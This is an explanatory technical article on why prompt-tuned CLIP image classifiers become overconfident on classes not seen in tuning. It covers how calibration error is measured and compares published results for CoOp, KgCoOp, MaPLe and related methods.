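# Overconfidence of prompt-tuned CLIP models on classes not seen in tuning

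## How prompt tuning changes CLIP, and what calibrated confidence means

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a 2021 OpenAI model that classifies images by comparing them with text. A user supplies an image and a list of candidate labels, and CLIP returns a probability for each label. The highest probability is the model's confidence in its answer. Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a task, such as telling flower species apart, with little computation. It trains a few input vectors on a small set of labelled images and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The tuned model still accepts labels for which the tuning set had no images. On those labels its confidence is often much higher than its accuracy, and since 2024 several research groups have tried to measure, explain and close that gap.

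### How CLIP turns an image into a probability

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder maps an image to a vector, called its embedding, and the text encoder maps text to a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both on 400 million pairs of images and captions in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. The training raised the cosine similarity of matching pairs and lowered it for mismatched ones. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way.

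CLIP has no built-in list of classes, so the user has to supply one. With zero-shot CLIP, meaning the model without any tuning, this takes one handwritten sentence per class, typically "a photo of a {class}" with the class name filled in. The text encoder turns each sentence into a text embedding. The score of class *c* for image *x*, called its logit, is then

$$L_c(x) = 100 \cdot \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_c))$$

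where φ is the image encoder, ψ the text encoder and *t_c* the sentence for class *c*. A softmax over the candidate labels converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, as LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) write in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{L_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{L_j(x)}}$$

The factor of 100 comes from pretraining. CLIP learned a temperature, the number it divides similarities by, along with its other weights. The temperature started at 0.07 and could not go below 0.01, according to *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023). Dividing by 0.01 is the same as multiplying by 100, which is the maximum in Radford and colleagues' list of settings. Later work generally treats this factor as a constant, and the prompt tuning methods below do not change it.

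Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with "a photo of a rose" and 0.28 with "a photo of a tulip", the only two candidates. Multiplying by 100 gives logits of 30 and 28, and the softmax then gives the rose a probability of 88%. Without the factor of 100, the probability would be 50.5%. With the factor, widening the gap between the similarities from 0.02 to 0.04 raises the rose's probability to 98%.

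The predicted label is "rose" in all of these cases. The prediction depends only on the order of the similarities, while the confidence depends on the gaps between them. Spreading the similarities further apart without reordering them therefore raises the confidence and leaves the accuracy unchanged. Confidence also depends on the number of labels. If fifty labels had a similarity of 0.28 instead of one, the model would still predict "rose", but with only 13% confidence.

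### What the learned vectors replace

Small changes to the wording of the handwritten sentence can noticeably affect CLIP's accuracy. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, found that inserting "a" before the class name raised accuracy on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, by more than 5%. Finding good wording by trial and error is slow, so they proposed a method that learns it, called CoOp (Context Optimization).

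The text encoder does not work on letters. It first looks up a vector for each word or word fragment, in CLIP a list of 512 numbers, so that "a photo of a" reaches the network as four vectors followed by the vector or vectors for the class name. CoOp throws out the vectors for the handwritten words and puts trainable ones of the same size in their place. The prompt for class *c* becomes

$$t'_c = [v_1, v_2, \ldots, v_M, c]$$

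where *v₁* to *v_M* are the context vectors and *c* is still the ordinary word vector of the class name. The context vectors need not correspond to any real words. With four of them there are 2,048 numbers to train, against roughly 150 million in ViT-B/16, the version of CLIP that most of the calibration studies use.

The class name keeps its own slot in the prompt, so the same context vectors are used for every class. A conventional classifier stores one weight vector per training class and cannot score a class outside that list, whereas CLIP computes the equivalent vector from the class name. After tuning on roses and tulips, you can put "foxglove" in the slot to get a text embedding, and the softmax will give it a probability like any other class. But no pictures of foxgloves were used to tune the context vectors, so nothing in the tuning checked whether they suit that name.

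CoOp also has a variant with separate context vectors for each class, which Zhou and colleagues found useful for some tasks with very similar classes. This variant has no obvious way to handle an unseen class, which has no trained vectors, so work on unseen classes uses the version with shared context vectors.

### The prompt learners and their losses

CoOp trains the shared context vectors with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. For each labelled image the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct class, and the softmax runs only over the classes in the tuning set. In the rose example the loss is 0.13 at a confidence of 88% and 0.02 at 98%. So the loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct class's score and the others widens, even after the model already has the label right. Gradients pass back through the frozen text encoder and update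 only the context vectors. The image embeddings stay the same, so any change in CoOp's behaviour must come from the text embeddings.

CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization) makes the context depend on the image. In *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) added a small two-layer network that takes the image embedding as input and outputs one vector, which is added to each context vector. Training adjusts the context vectors and the network together, again with cross-entropy alone. They hoped that a prompt tied to the individual image would depend less on the particular classes in the tuning set. The design takes a lot of compute because the text encoder must process all the prompts separately for each image.

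KgCoOp (Knowledge-guided Context Optimization) keeps CoOp's vectors and changes the loss. Yao, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization*, had noticed that CoOp lost more accuracy on unseen classes the further its text embeddings moved from those of the handwritten prompt. The largest relative loss, about 21% on the texture dataset DTD, went with the largest distance. They therefore added a penalty on that distance:

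$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i=1}^{N_c} \lVert w_i - w_i^{clip} \rVert_2^2$$

Here *w_i* is the tuned text embedding of class *i*, *w_i^clip* is the embedding of "a photo of a {class}" for the same class, and *N_c* is the number of classes in the tuning set. The authors set the weight λ to 8. At λ = 0 the method is CoOp, so experiments can increase the penalty step by step from there and measure how confidence changes. The sum covers only the tuning classes, but the penalty also constrains the embeddings of other class names because all names share the context vectors.

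*MaPLe* (Multi-modal Prompt Learning; Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) adds trainable vectors to the first nine layers of the text encoder. A learned linear layer uses these to compute the vectors added to the image encoder, so the two encoders adapt together. The loss is plain cross-entropy. Unlike CoOp, MaPLe also changes the image embeddings, so an explanation of overconfidence based only on text embeddings may fit it less well.

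Three more methods appear regularly in the comparisons:

- ProGrad, from Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning*, trains CoOp's vectors but removes the part of each update that conflicts with zero-shot CLIP's predictions.
- ProDA, from Lu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Distribution Learning*, learns a whole collection of prompts, models their text embeddings as a Gaussian distribution and classifies with the mean.
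- PromptSRC, from Khattak, Wasim and colleagues (2023), in *Self-regulating Prompts*, puts prompts in both encoders, penalises departures from frozen CLIP's embeddings and predictions, and averages the prompts over the course of training.

KgCoOp, ProGrad and PromptSRC add a constraint that keeps the tuned model close to the original CLIP, which is the important difference for calibration. CoOp, CoCoOp and MaPLe have no such constraint and rely on cross-entropy and the frozen weights.

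### Base and novel classes

The usual test of these methods comes from the CoCoOp paper. Zhou and colleagues took 11 image datasets, including ImageNet, Flowers102, StanfordCars, Food101 and the satellite images of EuroSAT, and split each dataset's classes into two equal halves, the base classes and the novel classes (which many papers call "new"). They tuned on the base classes, with 16 labelled images per class, and then measured accuracy on each half separately.

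"Novel" classes are those absent from the tuning, though CLIP's 400 million captioned training images may well include many roses and sports cars. The novel classes are also easier for zero-shot CLIP, which averages 74.2% accuracy on them and 69.3% on the base classes. A difference between the base and novel halves after tuning is therefore not all due to the tuning, so it is fairer to compare a tuned model with zero-shot CLIP on the same half.

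### What calibrated confidence means

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence, for example, it should label about 80% correctly, and the same holds at every other confidence level. The model is overconfident if it gets fewer right than that, and underconfident if it gets more right. Over a whole test set, mean confidence minus accuracy gives a signed gap, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. Most papers instead report the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level.

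Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that predicts with 50% confidence and is right half the time is calibrated, even though its accuracy is poor. One that is right 95% of the time but predicts with 80% confidence is very accurate and underconfident. Tuning can therefore make a calibrated classifier underconfident simply by raising its accuracy while its confidence stays the same.

### How the question arose

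*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) reported that zero-shot CLIP was well calibrated, and the later papers on prompt tuning start from that result. In later measurements, zero-shot CLIP still has an average ECE of around 4% over the 11 datasets, and its ECE reaches 9% on EuroSAT's novel classes.

CoOp greatly improved accuracy on the base classes but greatly reduced it on the novel ones. Researchers designed its successors to recover the lost accuracy rather than to reduce overconfidence. The table gives average accuracy over the 11 datasets, with the tuned models trained on 16 images per base class.

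| Method | Base classes (%) | Novel classes (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.34 | 74.22 | Zhou and colleagues |
| CoOp | 82.69 | 63.22 | Zhou and colleagues |
| CoCoOp | 80.47 | 71.69 | Zhou and colleagues |
| KgCoOp | 80.73 | 73.60 | Yao and colleagues |
| MaPLe | 82.28 | 75.14 | Khattak and colleagues |

(The CoOp figure is not very stable. Yao and colleagues also list it at 67.99% on the novel classes, nearly five points higher.) Judged by accuracy, the field had more or less solved its problem by 2023. But accuracy doesn't take the probabilities into account, so a method can rank higher in the table while its confidence becomes useless.

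A few groups examined the calibration of fine-tuned CLIP in 2023, but only on base classes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) were the first to include novel classes, in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*. They ran all seven prompt learners on the 11 datasets and found that tuned models were underconfident on base classes and overconfident on novel ones.

*Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and Wei, 2025) compared two prompt-tuning methods, CoOp and KgCoOp, on StanfordCars. CoOp stayed calibrated on the base classes but became overconfident on the novel ones, while KgCoOp stayed calibrated on the novel classes but became underconfident on the base ones. Overall, prompt-tuned CLIP tends to be more confident on novel classes than its accuracy justifies, most clearly with CoOp. On base classes, its confidence is close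 to its accuracy or below it, depending on the method.

Overconfidence is usually more dangerous than underconfidence for someone who acts on the model's confidence. Suppose a clinic or a factory automatically accepts the model's label when its confidence is above some threshold and sends the remaining images to a person. Underconfidence gives that person more images to check than necessary, while overconfidence lets wrong labels through unchecked. Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, warn of medical imaging tools that overlook abnormalities and vehicles that miss obstacles. The gap between confidence and accuracy can be large. On DTD, Wang and colleagues found that CoOp's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 42 points among predictions with around 90% confidence, so about half of those labels were wrong.

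The user would also have difficulty noticing this overconfidence, because the labelled images available are normally those collected for tuning, which show base classes. A check on held-out images from that collection would show that CoOp's confidence is well calibrated.

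## Testing a tuned model for overconfidence on novel classes

Testing for this overconfidence requires labelled images from classes not used in tuning. Researchers get these by dividing a standard dataset by class, tuning on some classes and testing on the others. Someone testing their own model can divide their labelled classes the same way and treat the result as an estimate for classes they haven't labelled.

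### The base-to-novel protocol

The test starts by splitting one dataset's classes into a base half and a novel half. Both halves then contain the same kind of image from the same source, so a difference between them is not due to a different camera, for example. Equal halves also keep the two lists of candidate labels about the same length, which matters because confidence tends to fall as the list grows. The lists still vary in length between datasets. *M-PFT* (Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues, 2026) reports 5 base and 5 novel classes for EuroSAT and 500 of each for ImageNet.

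The next step is to tune the prompt learner on the base classes, usually with 16 labelled images per class. That comes to 80 images for EuroSAT and 8,000 for ImageNet. The number 16 is a convention, and using it makes a new result comparable with most published figures. Papers generally also keep each method's official settings, including its training length, so differences in training length may confound comparisons between methods.

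Researchers usually repeat the tuning with three random seeds and average the results, because the outcome of tuning a prompt on so few images depends on chance. For MMRL, a recent prompt learner, Ahamed and colleagues found that the standard deviation of ECE on novel classes averaged 0.47 points over ten datasets, but was 1.03 on EuroSAT and 2.08 on FGVCAircraft, a dataset of aircraft models. They also list a standard deviation of exactly zero for the scene dataset SUN397, which is very unlikely from three separate runs, so the true average is probably a little higher. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), who are not the group behind CoOp, used five seeds in *DeCoOp* and found that CoCoOp's accuracy on FGVCAircraft had a standard deviation of over 7 points. If two methods differ by half a point of ECE on a single dataset, I'd want more than three seeds before ranking them.

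After tuning, the model classifies test images from both the base and novel classes. For each image, you need the probability of the predicted label and whether that label is right. The protocol gives the model only the base class names for base images and only the novel class names for novel images, which is contentious.

Finally, zero-shot CLIP classifies the same images with the same lists of names, as a reference. On EuroSAT's novel classes, Wang and colleagues in 2024 measured an ECE of 12.7% for CoOp, only 3.6 points above the 9.1% for zero-shot CLIP. On DTD the figures were 26.9% and 6.9%, so tuning clearly caused most of the error there. The zero-shot result also depends on the handwritten prompt, so a report of the test should give the prompt's wording. In *DeCoOp*, Zhou and colleagues raised zero-shot accuracy over all of EuroSAT's classes from 41.4% to 48.9% by combining several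 handwritten prompts instead of using one.

### ECE and the signed gap

To compute ECE, you sort the *N* test images into *K* bins by confidence, for example 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. Each bin *b_k* counts in proportion to the number of images in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|b_k|}{N} \, \bigl| \mathrm{acc}(b_k) - \mathrm{conf}(b_k) \bigr|$$

The signed gap is the same sum without the absolute value, taken as confidence minus accuracy:

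$$\mathrm{gap} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|b_k|}{N} \, \bigl( \mathrm{conf}(b_k) - \mathrm{acc}(b_k) \bigr) = \overline{\mathrm{conf}} - \overline{\mathrm{acc}}$$

The bins drop out of the second formula, so the signed gap doesn't depend on how they are chosen.

Suppose a model classifies 100 images from novel classes. On 60 of them, its confidence is 0.9 and its accuracy is 0.7. On the other 40, its confidence is 0.5 and its accuracy is 0.55.

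$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \cdot 0.20 + 0.4 \cdot 0.05 = 0.14$$

$$\mathrm{gap} = 0.6 \cdot 0.20 - 0.4 \cdot 0.05 = +0.10$$

As a check, the mean confidence is 0.74 and the model gets 42 + 22 = 64 images right, which again gives +0.10. The model is overconfident overall but slightly underconfident on the 40 harder images.

Swapping confidence and accuracy in both groups gives a model that is 70% confident and 90% right on the 60 images, and 55% confident and 50% right on the 40. Its ECE is still 0.14, but its signed gap is −0.10, so it is underconfident. A high ECE on novel classes therefore doesn't by itself show overconfidence.

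ECE can never be smaller than the absolute value of the signed gap. This is the triangle inequality: if *w_k* is a bin's share of the images and *d_k* its confidence minus its accuracy, then

$$\Bigl| \sum_k w_k d_k \Bigr| \le \sum_k w_k |d_k|$$

Positive and negative bins can cancel on the left side, where the absolute value comes after the sum, but not on the right. The two sides are equal when no two bins err in opposite directions. You can also use the ECE and the gap to calculate how much of the ECE comes from each kind of bin. Overconfident bins contribute (ECE + gap)/2, which is 0.12 in the first example, and underconfident bins contribute (ECE − gap)/2, which is 0.02.

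The bound is useful for reading papers, which nearly always give ECE and accuracy but rarely the signed gap. For example, CoOp's ECE on EuroSAT is 12.7%, so its mean confidence is within 12.7 points of its accuracy. The bound also shows why subtracting two ECEs is risky. CoOp's ECE on EuroSAT is only 3.6 points above zero-shot CLIP's, but if zero-shot CLIP were underconfident there and CoOp overconfident, tuning could have moved the signed gap by as much as 21.8 points. It is safer to subtract zero-shot CLIP's signed gap from the tuned model's, using the same novel images for both. Recording mean confidence and accuracy separately also helps, since a change in either can widen the gap.

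### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence level. Wang and colleagues describe sorting the predictions into bins, then computing the average confidence and the fraction of correct predictions in each bin. The diagram plots the fraction correct against the average confidence. Points lie on the diagonal where the model is calibrated, below it where the model is overconfident, and above it where it is underconfident.

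A table can show the same information. Wang and colleagues list confidence minus accuracy in ten bins for DTD's novel classes. With CoOp, the gap is positive in all nine bins where it isn't zero, ranging from 16 to 42 points. Since there are no negative gaps to offset these, CoOp's ECE of about 27% on DTD should be very nearly its signed gap, and the model is clearly overconfident. MaPLe's bins are mixed, with underconfidence of 13 points in the 20 to 30% bin and overconfidence of 38 points in the 60 to 70% bin.

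A reliability diagram can mislead if it omits the number of images per bin. A bin with four images can be far off the diagonal by chance, but the gap looks as serious as it would in a bin with four hundred. Printing the counts under the bins helps readers judge each gap.

Sharifdeen and colleagues instead plot a histogram of the model's confidence in its wrong predictions on novel classes. They take many high-confidence errors as a sign of overconfidence. The histogram is useful for showing how many errors would pass a confidence threshold, but it can't replace the reliability diagram, because a calibrated model can also make many high-confidence errors. If a calibrated model makes 10,000 predictions at 95% confidence, about 500 of them will be wrong.

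### What ACE, MCE and PIECE add

Calibration papers on prompt tuning often report three metrics related to ECE. The table gives ECE and these three metrics as Wang and colleagues measured them in 2025 on novel classes, averaged over the 11 datasets.

| Metric (%) | Zero-shot CLIP | CoOp |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 4.61 | 14.58 |
| ACE | 4.58 | 14.50 |
| MCE | 1.21 | 3.72 |
| PIECE | 6.55 | 15.27 |

ACE (adaptive calibration error) chooses the bin edges so that every bin holds about the same number of images. With fixed edges, as in ECE, a confident model puts most of its predictions into the top bin and leaves the others nearly empty. The choice makes little difference here, since average ACE and ECE on novel classes were within 0.1 points of each other for all seven prompt learners that Wang and colleagues tested in 2024.

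MCE (maximum calibration error) is supposed to be the gap in the worst bin, which would matter to someone who acts only on predictions in a certain range. The published values can't be that gap, because ECE is an average of the bins' gaps and can't exceed the largest one, yet the table lists an MCE of 3.72% beside an ECE of 14.58%. Ahamed and colleagues' figures have the same problem. The code may multiply each bin's gap by the bin's share of the images before taking the maximum. A published MCE of 4% therefore doesn't mean that every bin is within 4 points, and one should compute the worst bin's gap directly.

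PIECE (proximity-informed ECE) looks for errors that cancel inside a bin. It uses an image's proximity, which is high if the image's embedding lies close to its nearest neighbours in a held-out set. One version of it, with *z* the image's embedding and the sum over its *K* nearest neighbours *x_i*, is

$$P(z) = \exp\Bigl( -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert z - x_i \rVert_2 \Bigr)$$

PIECE groups images by proximity as well as confidence, then applies the ECE formula to these smaller groups. Suppose a confidence bin is 10 points overconfident on unusual images and 10 points underconfident on an equal number of typical ones. These errors cancel in ECE, but in PIECE the bin has an average error of 10 points. By the triangle inequality, splitting the bins cannot lower the total, so PIECE is at least as large as ECE on the same confidence bins. Part of the increase may be noise because the groups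 are smaller.

None of the three metrics indicates whether confidence is above or below accuracy. Like ECE, they can confirm that a model is miscalibrated on novel classes, but not that it is overconfident.

### Small test sets and the choice of bins

Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite test set. If a bin contains 83 images at 75% confidence, the model won't get exactly 75% of them right, and ECE counts a deviation in either direction as an error. DTD has the fewest novel test images, 828. If they are spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 3.5%. The figure is 1.6% for EuroSAT's 3,900 images and 0.6% for ImageNet's 25,000. Averaging ECE over three seeds doesn't remove this excess, because ECE takes the absolute value of each deviation before the averaging, so deviations in opposite directions can't cancel.

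ProGrad's ECE of 4.2% on DTD's novel classes is thus hard to distinguish from perfect calibration. The signed gap is a better test because chance deviations in different bins tend to cancel, so it has no upward bias. Its standard error on 828 images is about 1.4 points for a calibrated model with the same spread of confidence. ProGrad's per-bin gaps on DTD are positive in seven of the nine bins where they differ from zero, which suggests mild overconfidence that the ECE alone could not establish.

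Using too few or too many bins can distort the ECE. With too few, opposite errors fall into the same bin and cancel. In the example with 100 images, putting all of them in one bin reduces the ECE from 0.14 to 0.10, the absolute value of the signed gap. With too many, each bin holds so few images that random variation inflates the ECE. On DTD's novel images, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 11% with 100 bins instead of ten. Ten is a sensible default for test sets of this size, but it is more important to use the same number for the tuned model and zero-shot CLIP, and to report it.

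### Few classes: EuroSAT

EuroSAT has enough novel images, but they cover only five classes. If the tuned prompt works badly with one of those five class names, perhaps a fifth of the test images are affected. More images of the same classes would make the measurement more precise but not more representative. With only five labels, confidence also can't fall below 20%, the value when all five tie, so the lowest bins stay empty.

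EuroSAT's results can strongly affect an average over all datasets. Ahamed and colleagues tested KgCoOp on SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, with and without the correction proposed by Sharifdeen and colleagues. The correction seemed to do harm on novel classes, raising the average ECE over ten datasets from 3.48% to 4.47%. Almost all of that increase came from EuroSAT's five novel classes, where ECE rose from 12.96% to 21.71%. Without EuroSAT, the averages are 2.42% and 2.55%.

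Additional seeds help only partly, because they change the tuning run but not the protocol's split into base and novel classes. An extra check that takes little work would be to swap the halves, tuning on the novel classes and testing on the base ones. This would also address the problem that the novel halves are easier for zero-shot CLIP.

### Averages that hide the direction

Averages over datasets can hide whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. If a model is overconfident by 10 points on one dataset and underconfident by 10 on another, its average signed gap is zero and it looks calibrated. Its average ECE is at least 10%, which reveals the miscalibration, but a reader who expects overconfidence will probably interpret it as 10 points of overconfidence. It's best to report the signed gap for each dataset and the number of datasets on which it is positive.

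Combining base and novel classes into one figure has the same drawback, and their confidence gaps typically have opposite signs. Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper has a combined column labelled as the harmonic mean of base and novel ECE, but the values are ordinary averages. For CoOp, the column gives 8.82% for a base ECE of 3.07% and a novel ECE of 14.58%, whose harmonic mean is 5.07%. You can't tell from either kind of average whether the problem is on base or novel classes. A single signed gap over all the images would be worse, because underconfidence on base classes would offset overconfidence on novel ones.

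### Separate label lists

The protocol gives the model an easier task than most users would. An image from a novel StanfordCars class is compared only with the 98 novel class names, not the 98 base names, so the model can't mistake the car for a base class. Zhou and colleagues object in *DeCoOp* that in deployment there is no way to tell in advance which list applies to an image. They propose scoring every image against the joint list of base and novel names.

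On the joint list of base and novel names, zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on novel images averages 65.5% over the 11 datasets, compared with about 74% when it chooses from the novel names alone. CoOp's accuracy on novel images with the joint list is 57.7%. Over base and novel images together, CoOp is slightly ahead of zero-shot CLIP, at 65.6% against 63.9%. Tuning can also make it harder to tell base and novel images apart. Zhou and colleagues measured how often a random base image gets a higher top probability among the base classes than a random novel image does. This happened 80.7% of the time for zero-shot CLIP and 78.7% for CoCoOp.

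The effect of the joint list on overconfidence is harder to predict. If the prediction stays the same, the extra labels can only lower confidence, but they may change the prediction. Suppose the tuned model gives a photo of a foxglove logits of 28 for "foxglove" and 27 for "bluebell", both novel classes. On the novel list, it predicts "foxglove" with 73% confidence. If the joint list adds the base class "rose" with a logit of 31, the prediction becomes "rose" with 94% confidence, so the model is now wrong and more confident than before. One would have to measure whether such cases outweigh the general fall in confidence.

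A brief search found no published calibration errors for the joint list. Zhou and colleagues report results on accuracy and the detection of novel images, and the follow-up *OpenworldAUC* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does the same. Its proposed metric takes pairs of one base and one novel image and counts how often the model classifies both correctly and gives the base image the higher score for belonging to a base class, so it doesn't measure calibration.

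Hua and colleagues point out that accuracy on the joint list depends on the mix of images, because it is the average of the accuracies on base and novel images weighted by their shares. The same is true of the signed gap. Suppose that on the joint list a model is underconfident by 5 points on base images and overconfident by 15 on novel ones. With equal numbers of each, its overall gap is +5. If 90% of the images show base classes, the gap is −3 and the model appears underconfident, even though it is just as overconfident on novel images as before. Tests on the joint list should therefore still report base and novel images separately.

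The evidence published so far on overconfidence applies most directly to users who know that only novel classes can occur, such as someone who tunes a model on last year's products and then uses it to sort a delivery of entirely new ones.

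## Results for each prompt learner

Wang and colleagues published the first set of results for the older prompt learners in 2024, and it is still the fullest. They followed the usual protocol, with ViT-B/16, 16 images per base class and three runs for each learner and dataset. The table shows their average ECE over the 11 datasets. The last column shows the number of datasets on which a learner's ECE on novel classes is higher than zero-shot CLIP's.

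| Model | Base ECE (%) | Novel ECE (%) | Datasets with higher novel ECE than zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 3.58 | 4.43 | – |
| CoOp | 2.95 | 13.84 | 10 of 11 |
| CoCoOp | 3.71 | 6.29 | 5 of 11 |
| MaPLe | 2.76 | 5.77 | 4 of 11 |
| KgCoOp | 5.83 | 4.36 | 5 of 11 |
| ProDA | 5.11 | 4.27 | 4 of 11 |
| ProGrad | 5.76 | 4.22 | 4 of 11 |
| PromptSRC | 3.76 | 3.84 | 3 of 11 |

These averages vary much more between learners than the paper's general claim of overconfidence on novel classes and underconfidence on base ones suggests. CoOp's novel ECE is three times zero-shot CLIP's. CoCoOp's is 1.9 points higher than zero-shot CLIP's and MaPLe's is 1.3 points higher, and in both cases the increase comes from a minority of the datasets. The other four learners show no increase on average. KgCoOp's novel ECE is almost the same as zero-shot CLIP's, although it nearly doubles on FGVCAircraft.

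CoOp and KgCoOp are the most closely matched pair in the table. Both use 16 context vectors, the same learning rate and batch size, and 200 passes through the tuning images. KgCoOp adds only its penalty, which should therefore account for nearly all of the difference between 13.84% and 4.36%. The other learners are harder to compare because MaPLe makes only five passes through the images and CoCoOp ten. CoOp's results might be closer to theirs if it were tuned for fewer passes.

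The order is almost reversed on base classes. MaPLe, CoOp and CoCoOp have the three lowest base ECEs and the three highest novel ECEs. None of the three is constrained to stay close to the original CLIP, but that can't fully explain the pattern, because ProDA isn't either and its errors look more like KgCoOp's. CoOp's base ECE is about 3%, so its mean confidence on base classes is typically within 3 points of its accuracy, and any underconfidence there is small compared with its error on novel classes.

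On ImageNet, ProDA slightly improved calibration on novel classes, with an ECE of 1.59% against 2.09% for zero-shot CLIP. Its ECE on base classes is 4.82%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to underconfidence. This is roughly triple zero-shot CLIP's 1.51% on the same classes, a figure given in their detailed results. They instead compare it with 3.58%, which is the zero-shot average over all 11 datasets.

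In this example, the paper reports overconfidence on novel classes only for ProDA with a correction fitted on base classes. Temperature scaling, the most common correction, divides all logits by a single temperature fitted on held-out images. It reduced ProDA's base ECE to 1.94% but raised its novel ECE to 3.90%. Density-ratio calibration, which uses image proximity, raised the novel ECE to 3.86%.

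### Dual miscalibration or a trade-off

Some researchers say prompt tuning causes "dual miscalibration", in which the same tuned model is underconfident on base classes and overconfident on novel ones. Wang and colleagues described this pattern in 2024, and Sharifdeen and colleagues and Ahamed and colleagues adopted their description in 2026. Sharifdeen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the margin between the highest and second-highest logits, which they say tuning makes too small on base classes and too large on novel ones. Ahamed and colleagues argue that tuning moves the text embeddings of base classes too close together, which limits how confident the model can be. Both groups designed corrections with one term for underconfidence and another for overconfidence.

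The other interpretation, from Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper, is a trade-off in which each method keeps one group of classes calibrated but worsens calibration on the other. Two of that paper's three authors also worked on the 2024 paper. Wang and colleagues argue that CoOp raises confidence on all classes, which makes the model overconfident on novel classes because accuracy rises only on the base classes. KgCoOp keeps confidence near its original level on all classes, so the novel classes stay calibrated, but the model becomes underconfident on the base classes as its accuracy there improves.

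If the dual miscalibration reading is right, KgCoOp's confidence on novel classes is too high and needs correcting. If the trade-off reading is right, its confidence on those classes is about as reliable as zero-shot CLIP's, and the base classes need attention instead.

The two papers also seem to conflict on what happens to the logits of base-class images. Sharifdeen and colleagues say that the margins shrink. Wang and colleagues (2025) found on DTD that the gap widened for both base and novel classes, but they measured it from the highest logit to the average of the others, not to the runner-up. The findings could both be true if tuning moves most of the wrong classes' logits further below the highest but leaves one close to it. Confidence depends mainly on the logits closest to the highest, so the average gap is less informative than the margin.

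### Evidence on the direction of the errors

The average ECEs can't show whether a learner is underconfident on base classes, but temperature scaling gives indirect evidence. If a model is underconfident on base classes, a temperature fitted on those classes will raise its confidence on every image and worsen any overconfidence on novel classes. If the model is overconfident on base classes, the fitted temperature will lower its confidence, which should help if it is also overconfident on novel classes.

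Wang and colleagues ran this experiment in 2024 to show that corrections fitted on base classes don't transfer to novel ones. The table gives their average ECE on novel classes before and after scaling.

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGrad | 4.22 | 10.25 | +6.03 |
| KgCoOp | 4.36 | 8.49 | +4.13 |
| ProDA | 4.27 | 7.70 | +3.43 |
| PromptSRC | 3.84 | 6.77 | +2.93 |
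| CoCoOp | 6.29 | 9.18 | +2.89 |
| MaPLe | 5.77 | 6.68 | +0.91 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 4.43 | 5.20 | +0.77 |
| CoOp | 13.84 | 12.95 | −0.89 |

KgCoOp, ProGrad and ProDA have the highest base ECE and also the largest increases here, as one would expect if most of their base error is underconfidence. PromptSRC and CoCoOp also appear to be underconfident on base classes, though less so. MaPLe's increase is about the same as zero-shot CLIP's, so there is little sign that tuning made it underconfident. These indications are rough because some of the temperatures were fitted on very few images, such as 20 for EuroSAT.

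CoOp is the exception, and its average combines two patterns. Scaling raised its novel ECE on seven datasets, which fits underconfidence on base classes, but lowered it on ImageNet, SUN397, DTD and FGVCAircraft. The clearest case is DTD, where novel ECE fell from 26.86% to 10.67%. CoOp is overconfident at practically every confidence level on DTD's novel classes, so only a reduction in confidence could have helped that much. Because the scaling was fitted only on base images, the model must have been overconfident on those too. CoOp therefore seems to be overconfident on both base and novel classes in some datasets, which neither reading predicts.

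In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested CoOp, CoCoOp, KgCoOp, MaPLe and PromptSRC with a temperature fitted on ImageNet, which lowered the models' confidence. They applied it to both the base and novel classes of the benchmark datasets. For all five models, average ECE fell on novel classes and rose on base classes. KgCoOp's fell from 4.48% to 3.36% on novel classes and rose from 5.82% to 8.49% on base classes.

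This suggests that even KgCoOp is slightly overconfident on novel classes. The dual reading thus gives the right direction for KgCoOp's errors, but not their size. Zero-shot CLIP's ECE on novel classes is about as high, so KgCoOp's overconfidence there is no reason to prefer zero-shot CLIP.

### How well the trade-off holds

Wang and colleagues also tested the trade-off within individual learners by adding KgCoOp's penalty to them. One was CoPrompt, which trains its prompts to stay consistent with the original CLIP. The table gives average ECE over the 11 datasets.

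| Learner | Base, without penalty (%) | Base, with penalty (%) | Novel, without penalty (%) | Novel, with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 3.07 | 5.82 | 14.49 | 4.48 |
| MaPLe | 2.75 | 4.01 | 5.46 | 4.29 |
| CoPrompt | 2.60 | 4.01 | 5.96 | 4.99 |

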